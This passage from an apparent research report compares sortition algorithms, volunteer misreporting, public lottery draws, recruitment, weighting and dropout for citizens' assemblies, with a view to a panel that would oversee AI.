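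Their program gets the same result by counting. The number of ways to complete a partly filled panel equals the number in which the next volunteer joins plus the number in which she doesn't, so the program can build up the total without listing any panels. It then goes through the pool in order. Two of the seven valid panels include Ana, so she gets in with probability 2/7, and if she does, Dan and Ed have equal chances of joining her. If she doesn't, five panels remain, two of them with Bea, who gets in with probability 2/5, and so on. Each panel is chosen with probability exactly 1/7. A medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, too many to track at once, so the program tracks as many as it can and discards any drawn panel that breaks the others.

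| Method | Ana, Bea, Cleo (each) | Dan, Ed (each) | Fay, Gus (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat at a time | 23.8% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| LEXIMIN | 25.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 23.3% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| MAXENTROPY | 28.6% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

Fay and Gus have a low chance of selection under MAXENTROPY because only one of the seven possible panels includes them. De Azevedo and Gölz's variant, FAIRMAXENTROPY, takes target probabilities, such as LEXIMIN's, and finds the most unpredictable lottery that matches them. In the example, it would keep each person's chance under LEXIMIN but spread the remaining 75% evenly over the other six panels, so Ana could sit with Ed after all.

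### Tests on real pools

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues compared LEGACY with LEXIMIN on ten pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. They ran LEGACY 10,000 times to estimate its figures below, which are upper limits at 99% confidence.

| Pool | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
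| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
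| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

In every pool except MASS LBP's, whose quotas were unusually loose, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of selection, though LEXIMIN met the same quotas without doing so. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all chances are equal and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all the chance, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower under LEXIMIN in every pool except MASS LBP's. LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary laptop.

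LEGACY gave a low chance of selection to volunteers most of whose characteristics were over-represented in the pool. Such people may volunteer more readily, but the paper's rough calculation indicates that this could not even out their chances over the whole process. In the median pool, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, so the neglected volunteers would have had to accept invitations 100 times as often as other people. That is impossible with typical response rates of 2% to 5%.

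LEXIMIN is less good at keeping the highest selection probability low. Baharav and Flanigan measured that probability in nine real pools and found that LEXIMIN's was twice the lowest achievable value in one pool and 3.5 times in another. They also tested MINIMAX, which only limits the highest probability, and it gave somebody no chance of selection in eight of the nine pools. GOLDILOCKS came within 10% of the best possible value for both the highest and the lowest probability in seven pools. This slightly overstates its performance, because in four pools the quotas forced somebody's probability to 100%, so every method did equally well on the highest probability.

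De Azevedo and Gölz had a much larger collection of 86 real pools. MAXENTROPY produced a panel for 78 of them within their time limits. The eight pools where it failed all had at least eight features, and six of them were for panels of 82 people. MAXENTROPY could also fail to produce a panel in time for Frazier's 100-member council if its organisers set many quotas. The next table covers the 47 pools on which De Azevedo and Gölz could compare all four methods for fairness and the 39 on which they could compare them for diversity, so it leaves out the hardest pools.

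| | LEGACY | LEXIMIN | GOLDILOCKS | MAXENTROPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, average (lower is more equal) | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 |
| Lowest chance, average | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Lowest chance, median | 0.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Highest chance, average | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Distinct profiles on the panel (higher is more diverse) | 0.908 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.914 |
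| Correlation between features (lower is more diverse) | 0.602 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.599 |

A "profile" is a full combination of characteristics, such as a young rural woman with a degree. Panels from LEXIMIN and GOLDILOCKS contained fewer different profiles, and their members' characteristics were more strongly correlated. For instance, most of the older members might be the ones without degrees. The fairness targets don't explain this, since the profile score rose to 0.910 when de Azevedo and Gölz fed LEXIMIN's probabilities into FAIRMAXENTROPY. They suspect the cause is column generation, which may tend to add panels of below-average diversity. FAIRMAXENTROPY with LEXIMIN's targets would be an attractive compromise, but it finished on only 48 of the 86 pools, and on some of those it had time for just a couple of rounds of adjustment.

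Another of their tests covers characteristics for which organisers forget to set quotas. They removed one quota category at a time, such as age, ran each algorithm without it, and calculated how often the panel would still meet the missing quotas by chance. Across 554 such trials, the probability was often zero for methods that use column generation, because none of the few panels in their lottery met those quotas. Organisers of an AI panel may not think to set a quota for people whose jobs AI has changed, or may not know how many there are. MAXENTROPY can select any valid panel, including those with a sensible number of these people.

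On this evidence, LEXIMIN and GOLDILOCKS are better if the volunteers' equal claim to a seat matters most, and MAXENTROPY is better if a varied panel matters most. LEGACY's panels are about as varied as MAXENTROPY's, but the volunteers least likely to be chosen have a lower chance under LEGACY.

### Volunteers who misreport themselves

Quotas give people a reason to lie, because organisers mostly rely on what volunteers write about themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, use the example of a ten-person climate panel. Since 20% of the population is less concerned about climate change, that group gets two seats. The organisers invite 1,000 households and get 100 volunteers, of whom only four are less concerned, a proportion taken from a real pool. Each of the 96 concerned volunteers has an 8/96 chance of being selected,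 or about 8%. If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person's chance rises to 2/5, or 40%, and the concerned majority may get a ninth seat.

No algorithm can remove this incentive, because members of scarce groups need better chances of selection if the quotas are to be filled. But algorithms differ in how much a liar can gain. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues measure three kinds of damage: how far liars can raise their own chances, how far they can lower someone else's, and how many seats they can take from a group. They assume the worst case, in which lying has no downside and the liars know the algorithm and the whole pool.

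LEXIMIN does badly when volunteers can lie about themselves. The proof uses a pool like this invented one, which adapts the problem to AI. A panel of 20 must have exactly ten people who worry about AI and ten who don't, and exactly ten who use chatbots and ten who don't. The pool has 40 worried users, 40 unworried non-users, 120 worried non-users and no unworried users. The quotas can be met only if the panel has equally many worried non-users and unworried users, so none of the 120 worried non-users can serve. Then one of them claims to be an unworried user. Each panel that includes the liar has room for exactly one of the other 119. Their chances are now the lowest in the pool, and the only way to raise them is to seat the liar more often. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance as high as possible, so it seats the liar every time.

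Adding more volunteers in the same proportions does not help LEXIMIN, but it does help the other two methods.

| Chance that the liar gets a seat | 200 volunteers | 2,000 volunteers | 20,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 100% | 35% | 11% |
| MAXENTROPY | 93% | 44% | 7% |

MAXENTROPY improves as the pool grows because the number of valid panels without the liar grows faster than the number with the liar. But at response rates of 2% to 5%, recruiting even 2,000 volunteers would require sending between 40,000 and 100,000 letters. Organisers who found that most of their pool could not serve would presumably loosen the quotas first.

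The theoretical guarantees for the resistant methods are weaker than they sound. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MAXENTROPY is as hard to manipulate as any method can be, meaning that a liar's advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the pool size *n* grows. For a panel of *k* people, they assume that a valid panel can be formed using only combinations of characteristics that are each shared by at least a fixed fraction κ of the pool, plus *k* people. Their upper limit on anyone's chance of selection is then *k*/(κᵏ*n*). If the panel needs at least two such combinations, κ can't be more than one half, and for a panel of 40 the limit drops below 100% only when the pool has more than 44 trillion people. The proof shows how fast the advantage eventually falls, but organisers can't use it to work out a safe pool size.

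Baharav and Flanigan's guarantee for GOLDILOCKS looks more useful. If *c* volunteers lie, none of them can gain more than roughly √*c*/*n*, whereas LEXIMIN can let them gain *c*/*n* or more. But the guarantee requires that, before anyone lied, every volunteer could have served on some valid panel, which isn't true of the invented pool above. It also requires more than *k* volunteers with each combination of characteristics that occurs in the pool. With 240 combinations, a panel of 100 would need more than 24,000 volunteers. Baharav and Flanigan correctly reply that sending more letters enlarges every group, but hardly anyone has the budget to send that many.

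Experiments on real pools are therefore the better evidence. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues simulated a single liar in each of eight such pools, and copied each pool several times to imitate more volunteers. In one crude strategy, the liar answered every question with whichever answer was scarcest in the pool compared with the population. A liar can do this without access to the algorithm, by guessing who tends not to volunteer. Under LEXIMIN the strategy kept working however large the pool became. Methods that penalise high chances of selection became much safer as the pool grew, and the researchers think that doubling current pool sizes would make a substantial difference. But in every pool these methods, like MINIMAX, gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection. Baharav and Flanigan ran the crude strategy against GOLDILOCKS and found that it helped the liar far less than under a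 close relative of LEXIMIN, with little loss of fairness.

It is unclear how often volunteers lie. Practitioners have told Baharav and Flanigan that some do, usually by claiming to belong to a marginalised group, which organisers can't easily check, and that they seem to act alone.

An AI panel would attract better-organised attempts to manipulate the selection. A company that wants friendly members can't just enter its staff, because only people with an invitation can volunteer. If 10,000 of roughly 260 million American adults work for it, a mailing of 20,000 letters would reach fewer than one of them on average. But the company, a campaign against it, or a foreign state with a large online following could, without knowing who had been invited, publicly advise all its supporters to accept if they get a letter and to claim to hold whichever view of AI is likely to be scarce among volunteers.

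This is a reason to prefer GOLDILOCKS or MAXENTROPY to LEXIMIN for such a panel, and to recruit a large pool. Organisers could also restrict quotas to things they can verify, such as age and address. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues suggest dropping the features on which volunteers differ most from the population, which lowers the reward for lying. But attitude to AI would probably be one of those features, and without a quota for it the panel would keep whatever skew the volunteers had. That skew may be tolerable on a panel that reads safety reports. On a panel that decides how much risk is acceptable, members' attitudes are a large part of what the organisers want to sample, so the quota would be worth some risk of lying.

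### Drawing the panel in public

If a computer simply prints the names of 100 panel members, everyone else has to trust the person who ran the program. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia set a stricter standard, under which people without training in probability should be able to see each volunteer's chance of selection and check that the draw uses those chances.

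Their solution is a lottery over whole panels. The organisers compute 1,000 valid panels, possibly with repeats, number them from 000 to 999, and publish the list with the volunteers' names removed. Then they choose a panel by drawing three digits from lottery machines in front of an audience. A volunteer who appears on 83 of the 1,000 panels has an 8.3% chance of being selected, which they can check by counting. The American organisation Of By For chose a panel in Michigan this way in 2020. Each volunteer had a personal web page that showed how many panels they were on.

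Each person must appear on a whole number of panels in a printed list, so their chances may have to be rounded. In the example of the seven volunteers, LEXIMIN's lottery fits exactly on a list of eight panels: two copies each of Fay with Gus, Ana with Dan and Bea with Ed, and one each of Cleo with Dan and Cleo with Ed. It doesn't fit on a list of ten, because a volunteer with a 25% chance would have to appear on two and a half panels. However the organisers round, somebody appears on only two panels, and the lowest chance drops from 25% to 20%.

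Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved that, for panels of *k* people, a list of *m* panels always exists on which no volunteer's chance of selection changes by more than *k/m*. For a panel of 100 and a list of 1,000, that allows an error of ten percentage points, which would be too large to be useful if the average chance were 12.5%. Adding a fourth lottery machine allows a list of 10,000 and lowers the limit to one point. In practice, lists of 1,000 reproduced LEXIMIN's probabilities almost exactly on 11 real pools, and Baharav and Flanigan report the same for GOLDILOCKS.

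MAXENTROPY fits this procedure less well because its lottery covers far too many panels to print. De Azevedo and Gölz propose drawing the printed list at random from that lottery. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, they can guarantee with 99% confidence that no volunteer's chance of selection from the list differs from their chance under MAXENTROPY by more than 2.5 percentage points. With a list of 1,000 panels, the bound is 7.8 points. Before the list is drawn, each volunteer's chance is the same as under MAXENTROPY, because drawing a random list and then a random panel from it is equivalent to a single MAXENTROPY draw. However, a volunteer who checked how many of the printed panels included them might still find an unfairly low number.

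A public draw is worth the trouble for a panel that rival companies and governments have to trust. It could work even between governments that don't trust each other. The US and Chinese governments could each seal a three-digit number in an envelope, open them together, add the numbers and keep the last three digits. If at least one side picked its number at random and neither knew the other's, every panel on the list would be equally likely.

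A public draw gives less protection against bribery. De Azevedo and Gölz count unpredictability among MAXENTROPY's advantages, because a briber can't tell whom to approach. But quotas limit how unpredictable any draw can be. In at least half of the 47 pools they compared, some volunteer was certain or nearly certain of a seat, whichever of the four methods they used. If the possible panels were listed in print, these volunteers would see their names on all or nearly all of them and could seek bribes before the draw. The organisers of an AI panel should therefore publish the list only hours before the draw and reconsider any quota that guarantees someone a seat.

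Spectators also can't tell from watching the lottery machines how the list was made. They can see that no anonymous volunteer appears suspiciously often, but they would need the pool's private data to confirm that the stated algorithm produced the list. An auditor whom both sides accept could rerun the software on that data, since the code for these algorithms is public. The auditor would still have to take the pool as given, and a government that controls the register of addresses used for invitations can decide who has any chance of volunteering.

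## Recruitment records: who accepts the invitation

LEXIMIN and other selection algorithms can only draw panels from people who volunteer. Organisers' records show how many invited people volunteer and how they differ from those who don't.

### Acceptance rates

The organisers of British Columbia's 2004 assembly sent 23,034 letters and got 1,715 volunteers. Ontario's organisers sent 123,489 two years later and got 7,033. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) compares these acceptance rates with those of three Belgian panels, two of which appear below. Climate Assembly UK advised Parliament on cutting emissions to net zero. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes the Good Council, a private venture by the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn, who asked 50 residents to give away €25 million of her inheritance.

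| Process | Invitations | Volunteers | Acceptance rate | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 23,034 letters | 1,715 | 7.4% | 158 |
| Ontario, 2006 | 123,489 letters | 7,033 | 5.7% | 103 |
| G1000, Belgium, 2011 | Phone calls | Not given | 3.0% | 704 |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, Belgium, 2015 | 2,500 letters | 75 | 3.0% | 45 |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 30,000 letters to households | 1,727 | 5.8% of letters, 2.9% of people | 110 |
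| Good Council, Austria, 2024 | 10,000 letters | 1,424 | 14.2% | 50 |

Acceptance rates depend on who counts as invited. Anyone over 15 in a British household could answer the letter, and the average household had two such people, so the rate per person was half the rate per letter. Jacquet warns that organisers calculate these figures in very different ways. The rates he collected range from 1% for some American events to about 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament and a group of Spanish local juries.

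Even a 3% acceptance rate can fill a panel if organisers send enough letters. Ontario had 68 volunteers for each seat, and Climate Assembly UK had 16. The Belgian climate panel had fewer than two and ended up with 19 women and 26 men because the pool was too small to balance. The organisers of the G100, another Belgian panel, gave up on random recruitment. Volunteer callers phoned 115 randomly drawn numbers, and three of the people they called took part. The other 44 participants were friends, relatives and people who had seen an advertisement.

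Longer commitments don't clearly put people off. The G1000 lasted one day and 3% of invitees accepted, while British Columbia's assembly met for much of a year and 7.4% accepted, though the two recruited by different means. None of these bodies asked for anything like the 27 months in Frazier's proposal for an AI council. If only 0.5% of people accepted that, 20,000 letters would produce 100 volunteers for 100 seats, and organisers couldn't use quotas to choose among them. A national government could easily afford to send 200,000 letters instead, so finding enough people is the easier half of recruitment.

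### Who volunteers

Haselmayer compared each group's share of the Good Council's volunteers with its share of the Austrian population. The last column shows acceptance rates calculated from these ratios, assuming the letters reached every group in proportion to its size.

| Group | Share of volunteers divided by share of population | Implied acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2.27 | 32% |
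| Compulsory schooling only | 0.38 | 5% |
| Highest income quarter | 1.40 | 20% |
| Lowest income quarter | 0.60 | 9% |
| Aged 30–44 | 1.46 | 21% |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.60 | 9% |
| Born in Turkey or the former Yugoslavia | 0.33 | 5% |
| Thinks Austria's wealth distribution is unfair | 1.15 | 16% |
| Thinks it is fair | 0.55 | 8% |

In Austria, graduates were six times as likely to volunteer as people who had left school at the minimum age. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that education was also the strongest influence on volunteering for Climate Assembly UK. Other patterns were less consistent. Older people volunteered more in Britain and less in Austria, perhaps because €1,200 a weekend appeals more to people who are still paying for a home. Men volunteered slightly more than women in Britain, but at the same rate as women in Austria. Non-white Britons volunteered a little more than white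 Britons, while in Austria people born in more distant countries, such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, were overrepresented among volunteers.

Studies that Jacquet reviews found that participants also tended to have more political interest than the average citizen and more confidence that they could influence events. He adds that the skew is much smaller than in party activism and other traditional politics.

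Volunteers can differ most from the population in their opinion on the subject itself. Of the 1,715 usable volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, four were "not at all concerned" about climate change. In proportion to the population, that group would have held 6.5 of the 110 seats, or about 6%, so its share of the pool was roughly 25 times too small. The true gap may be smaller, because the population figure came from a 2016 survey and the British may have become more worried by 2020. Even so, no gap in the Austrian table is nearly as large.

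### Why people refuse

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of the three Belgian panels and found six reasons for refusing. Many people gave more than one. The three most common reasons were wanting to keep weekends for family or business, having a wedding or a class on the same day, and doubting that the panel would achieve anything. Less often, people felt incompetent, disliked speaking in front of strangers, or rejected politics altogether.

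Two of these reasons matter particularly for AI. A construction worker told Jacquet that he would gladly advise on a new roundabout but not on financing social security, because everyone has his own speciality. Frontier AI would presumably seem even further from most people's speciality. People who had rejected politics also saw consultation as a trick by the elite, even for the two panels that citizens had organised without government involvement. If they also distrust AI companies, an oversight panel would lose the people most inclined to doubt a company's assurances.

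The complaint about impact is easier to answer. None of the people who made it expected the panel's proposals to become law, but they wanted some sign that the message would reach the outside world. They could have that sign if the panel's mandate were published and companies were required to reply.

Interviews can't show how common each reason is, and Jacquet did not try to make the sample representative. People who dislike strangers' questions would probably have refused his interviews too.

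### What quotas repair

In the Good Council's second draw, the organisers used LEXIMIN with quotas on nine characteristics divided into 35 categories. The final panel differed from the population figures by an average of 1.5 percentage points. People with only compulsory schooling rarely volunteered, but the 126 who did were more than enough to fill 12 seats.

One of the nine characteristics was whether a person thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed. The organisers wanted 12 members who thought so, and had 191 volunteers to choose from. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that the organisers of a recent British panel on energy use set targets for both climate concern and political views. It notes that assemblies seldom select on political views and have ended up politically unbalanced as a result.

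The skew in unrecorded characteristics can be large. If half the population trusts public institutions, and 6% of trusting people accept an invitation against 2% of distrustful people at every age and level of education, three quarters of the pool will be trusting. Quotas on age and education would not correct this, because the skew is the same in every group. A panel of 100 would match the census on age and education but have about 75 trusting members instead of 50.

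Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities*, found a skew of this kind in a field experiment on nine one-day assemblies. The Austrian government held the assemblies in 2023 to discuss the lessons of the pandemic, and had invited 14,999 people. The researchers measured locus of control, which is how strongly people believe that their own efforts, rather than luck or other people, decide what happens to them. Participants believed this more strongly than a comparison sample of the population did. That sample consisted of people who had agreed to answer a survey, so the gap with the whole population may be wider.

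Self-selection also makes it hard to tell what an assembly does to its members, because those who are knowledgeable at the end may have been so on arrival. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared members with volunteers who had missed out in the draw, and both groups with a sample of the population. Since members and unselected volunteers had all come forward, a difference that emerged between them afterwards is due to taking part. Few assemblies survey the volunteers they did not choose, though it would be cheap.

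### Weighting for the chance of volunteering

LEXIMIN is designed to treat volunteers equally. Flanigan and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that aims to extend this to the whole population, including people who are unlikely to volunteer. It estimates each volunteer's chance of accepting an invitation and favours those who were unlikely to accept.

Let *q* be the chance that a person volunteers if invited. With *r* people invited and *k* seats, the method gives volunteer *i* the selection probability

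π(*i*) = *k* × (1/*q*(*i*)) / (sum of 1/*q* over the whole pool)

The sum in the denominator is close to *r*. Each invited person joins the pool with probability *q* and then adds 1/*q* to the sum, which makes an average contribution of 1. So π(*i*) is about *k*/(*r* × *q*(*i*)). In a population of *n*, a person's overall chance is the chance of an invitation, times the chance of accepting, times the chance in the draw:

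(*r*/*n*) × *q* × *k*/(*r* × *q*) = *k*/*n*

The *q* cancels, so everybody has the same overall chance of selection. Climate Assembly UK had 110 seats and reached about 60,000 people. A typical volunteer, with a *q* of 2.9%, would have a 6.3% chance in the draw, while the volunteer with the lowest estimated *q*, 0.78%, would have a 23.5% chance. A rounding procedure then turns these chances into panels that stay close to the quotas.

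Nobody observes *q*, because organisers know who volunteered but little about those who didn't. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the pool with 1,915 respondents to a general population survey. If a group's share of the pool is twice its share of the survey, its members must volunteer about twice as readily as the average person. To separate the effects of age, education and other characteristics, they assume that a person's probability of volunteering is a baseline probability, the same for everyone, multiplied by a further probability for each characteristic. In Britain they estimated the baseline at 8.8%.

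This requires several things to be true:

- everybody has some chance of volunteering, however small;
- that chance depends only on the characteristics the organisers record;
- each characteristic has its own separate effect, so that being old and being a graduate don't interact;
- the survey represents the population and asks about the same characteristics in the same way.

In a simulated population of 60 million, the method gave everyone a close to equal overall chance of selection. Under the selection method then in use, some people had less than half of an equal chance and others had 1.3 times an equal chance. But the researchers built the simulated people to behave exactly as the model assumes, so the result tests the mathematics more than it tests human behaviour.

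Adding climate concern made the formula fail. No selection probability can exceed 100%, so each invited person's chance of volunteering, *q*, must be at least *k*/*r*, the panel size divided by the number of people invited. That minimum was 0.18% here, but the pool implies a *q* of roughly 0.11% for people unconcerned about the climate. With 60,000 people invited, usable pools were so rare that the simulated selection chances all fell to zero. They became equal again in a simulation with 600,000 people invited. The older selection method also did badly. In 754 of 1,000 simulated pools, there were fewer unconcerned volunteers than the quota required.

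The method also shares the main weakness of quotas. Two volunteers with the same recorded characteristics get the same weight, even if one trusts institutions and the other is a sceptic of the kind who rarely volunteers. Organisers of an AI panel could reduce the problem by copying a question about AI from a national poll onto the registration form. The poll would have to be very recent, since opinions about AI may change a lot in a year.

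### Drawing municipalities first

All these calculations assume that everyone had the same chance of getting a letter. Ensuring this takes some work in Germany, because each municipality keeps its own population register and organisers have to ask each one for names. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) studied the procedure in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, using data from the federal parliament's assembly on nutrition. The organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of at most 80 of the country's more than 10,000 municipalities, and still give all 84 million residents an equal chance of getting one.

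For every resident to have an equal chance of receiving a letter, that chance must be one in 4,200. A town of 10,000 people should therefore get 2.4 letters on average, but organisers don't want to negotiate with a town hall for so few names. Instead, the town could get 250 letters if drawn and none otherwise, with a chance of being drawn of about 0.95%, since 0.95% × 250 ÷ 10,000 is one in 4,200. A city of a million could be certain to take part and get 238 letters. Many municipalities won't release more than about 10% of their residents' names, so villages can't take a full batch. Because all these conditions are hard to satisfy at once, organisers used to relax the limits on letters and municipalities. Gölz and colleagues found algorithms that meet all the conditions, separately within each of the 42 groups into which organisers had sorted municipalities by state and size.

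Giving everyone an equal chance of being invited doesn't guarantee a varied panel. More than 99% of municipalities get no letters in a given year, and the invited people live in clusters. This matters little on the final panel, where 160 members from 80 places would average two from each. It matters more if the subject is local, and a panel on AI could by chance include several towns with large data centres or none. Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes an extra safeguard in an earlier German assembly on democracy. When the planned letters would have gone to more than 2% of a municipality's residents, the organisers added another municipality, so that one family or circle of friends could not end up representing the place.

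The United States has no population register, so organisers write to addresses on postal lists. According to Gölz and colleagues, these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English. Weighting can partly correct for this, because a group that gets too few letters looks the same in the data as a group that rarely volunteers.

### A test on language models

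Correcting a panel's composition takes effort, and an experiment on AI models offers some evidence on whether it changes the panel's results. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,394 people from several countries had scored chatbots' answers. Developers train models on such scores, so the people who give them influence how the models behave.

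The researchers trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model. The first was trained on everyone's scores, and the second only on those of 230 raters whom the dataset's creators had marked as representative of the United States. The third was trained on the scores of a 145-member panel that LEXIMIN drew to match American adults on seven characteristics. The fourth was trained on everyone's scores, weighted by each rater's chance of being on such a panel. The models then answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. Another model, GPT-5.2, ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles.

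The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone in 62% of comparisons and beat the model trained on the 230 representative raters in 58%. The weighted model beat the one trained on everyone in only 52%. The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the gaps were smaller.

The 52% is probably the better guide to the effect of composition. Sana and colleagues prove that weighted training has, on average, the same objective as training on a panel from the lottery. If better composition explained the panel's success, weighting should have produced most of the gain. The researchers drew only one panel, so they may have been lucky with its 145 members. The panel's dataset was also smaller, so its model was trained on each example about 20 times instead of twice, although a shorter training run did not change the order. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the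 United States.

Composition seems to matter a little in this setting. The raters never met each other or heard evidence, and the quotas did not cover their opinions about AI. Correcting the composition could matter much more on a question where people who accept and people who decline disagree sharply.

### Remedies

The Good Council paid €1,200 a weekend and got an acceptance rate more than twice that of Austria's official climate council, which paid €100. But it also offered members €25 million to give away and attracted worldwide press coverage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of payment. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, by Kübler and Rochat, reviews better evidence from a US survey experiment, in which offering $25 made people more willing to attend a hypothetical discussion, though saying yes in a survey is easier than turning up.

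Payment also did not make the Austrian pool representative, as the figures for graduates show. It may still be useful because of the people it adds. In a survey of 302 people who had registered, money mattered more to the unemployed, those with little interest in politics and those who knew less about the subject. At the Good Council's rate, a panel of 100 that met for 12 weekends a year would cost €1.44 million in fees, which is small compared with the cost of frontier AI.

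Changing the wording of the invitation letter is the remedy with the strongest evidence, because Bechtold and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment. Some people got the standard letter, which asked for ideas and solutions. Others got one that stressed their own experiences, or one that stressed hearing different views, including those of people who seldom have a say. The letter about different views brought in the most applicants and narrowed, but did not close, the gap in locus of control, at no extra cost. For an AI panel, organisers could state in the letter that members need no technical knowledge, which addresses the fear that Jacquet's construction worker expressed.

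**Childcare and transport.** The three Belgian panels paid for travel, food and hotels, organised childcare and fetched people who could not travel alone, but only about 3% of those invited accepted. Such help may be necessary for some parents or disabled people, even if it does little to raise the overall acceptance rate. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) summarises an EU-funded brief that recommends this help throughout an assembly, not just at recruitment, but the summary gives no figures for its effect.

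Some German organisers knock on the doors of people who have not answered. In Democracy Technologies' *Achieving diversity in citizens assemblies*, practitioners argue that the 93% who don't respond include the people politics hears least, and that persuading them works better than correcting the pool with quotas. The consultancy ifok recorded more than 800 refusals in two projects, and reports in *Overcoming hurdles to participation* that people often refuse because of specific needs that organisers can meet. Both accounts come from people who do this work for a living, and neither has a comparison group. The G1000's recruiters rang hesitant people back several times and still had an acceptance rate of only 3%. A pilot that visited half of the non-responders, chosen at random, would show whether visits increase acceptance.

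Compulsory service would remove most self-selection. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017) reports that supporters of sortition disagree about it. Those who want large juries to listen to both sides and vote favour something close to compulsion, while those who want members to debate and write proposals think conscripting them would be a disaster. People accept compulsion for short periods on trial juries, and American federal grand juries can sit for 18 months, usually for a few days a month. But no assembly in these records was compulsory, and courts excuse many people for hardship, which allows some self-selection.

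A lighter duty might achieve much of the benefit. The law could require everyone who gets a letter to fill in a short form, as many countries do for a census, and leave service voluntary. Organisers would then know how refusers differ from volunteers, including in their opinions, instead of inferring it from an old survey.

### Volunteers with a stake in AI

An AI panel would attract people who already have strong views, but it is hard to predict which views. In Austria, people who thought the distribution of wealth unfair accepted about 2.1 times as often as those who thought it fair. If the 73% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not done enough to prevent harm volunteered 2.1 times as often as the rest, they would make up 85% of the pool. Enthusiasts might be just as eager, and then the pool would lack people who have never thought much about AI. A quota on attitudes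 could correct either skew if it were as large as Austria's, but if it were as large as the British climate pool's, organisers would have to send far more invitations to find enough volunteers from the underrepresented group.

Committed campaigners are a smaller but more acute problem. Suppose a movement for or against AI has a million supporters among 260 million American adults. A mailing of 20,000 letters would reach about 77 of them. If half accepted, and the other letters produced 600 volunteers, the movement's supporters would make up 6% of the pool but only 0.4% of the population. This would matter little in a vote of 100 people on acceptable risk, but more on a panel that reads confidential safety reports, because a single member could leak them.

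Financial interests need a different rule, because a quota would guarantee seats to the people who have them. Organisers could exclude current employees and contractors of AI companies and anyone with large direct shareholdings in them. They could not exclude everyone whose pension fund holds some technology shares, because that would remove much of the population and leave a poorer panel. They also should not exclude people who have lost their jobs to AI, because these people have a stake in the outcome but cannot profit from favouring one company. The Good Council is a precedent, since its members could give Engelhorn's money to almost any cause but not to themselves or people connected with them.

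## Attendance records: who drops out

Quotas gave people with little schooling their full share of seats on the Good Council, although few of them had volunteered. Dropout, a selected member's failure to attend or to finish the term, can reduce such a share. Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting. Some members withdraw in that time, and others don't appear on the first day. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, studied records from 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada, to find out who drops out.

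### Who leaves before the work begins

Young people, indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people in insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out at substantially higher rates than others. The pattern was largely the same in both countries, although a different organisation ran the assemblies in each. Assos and colleagues suggest that people usually drop out because of bad luck, such as an illness, childcare that falls through, a last-minute shift at work or a problem with transport, and that people with more money can more easily attend anyway. This is plausible, but the records don't include people's reasons for leaving.

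Suppose a quota reserves 10 of a panel's 40 seats for people with little schooling, and the draw meets it exactly. If 30% of this group and 10% of the other members leave, 7 of the group and 27 others remain, and the group's share falls from 25% to about 21%.

The size of these differences is less certain than their direction, because nobody had collected the data for this purpose. Some assemblies had not recorded every characteristic, and age bands differed between assemblies. For some Canadian assemblies, the researchers guessed members' incomes from how often they flew. The records also left out things that may matter, such as how far members lived from the venue or whether an organiser's emails had gone to spam. In two of the American assemblies, many people declined as soon as they heard they had been selected. Assos and colleagues left them out of their estimates, since the cause may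 have been a fault in the recruitment. Only seven of the 25 assemblies had records consistent enough to estimate each member's chance of dropping out.

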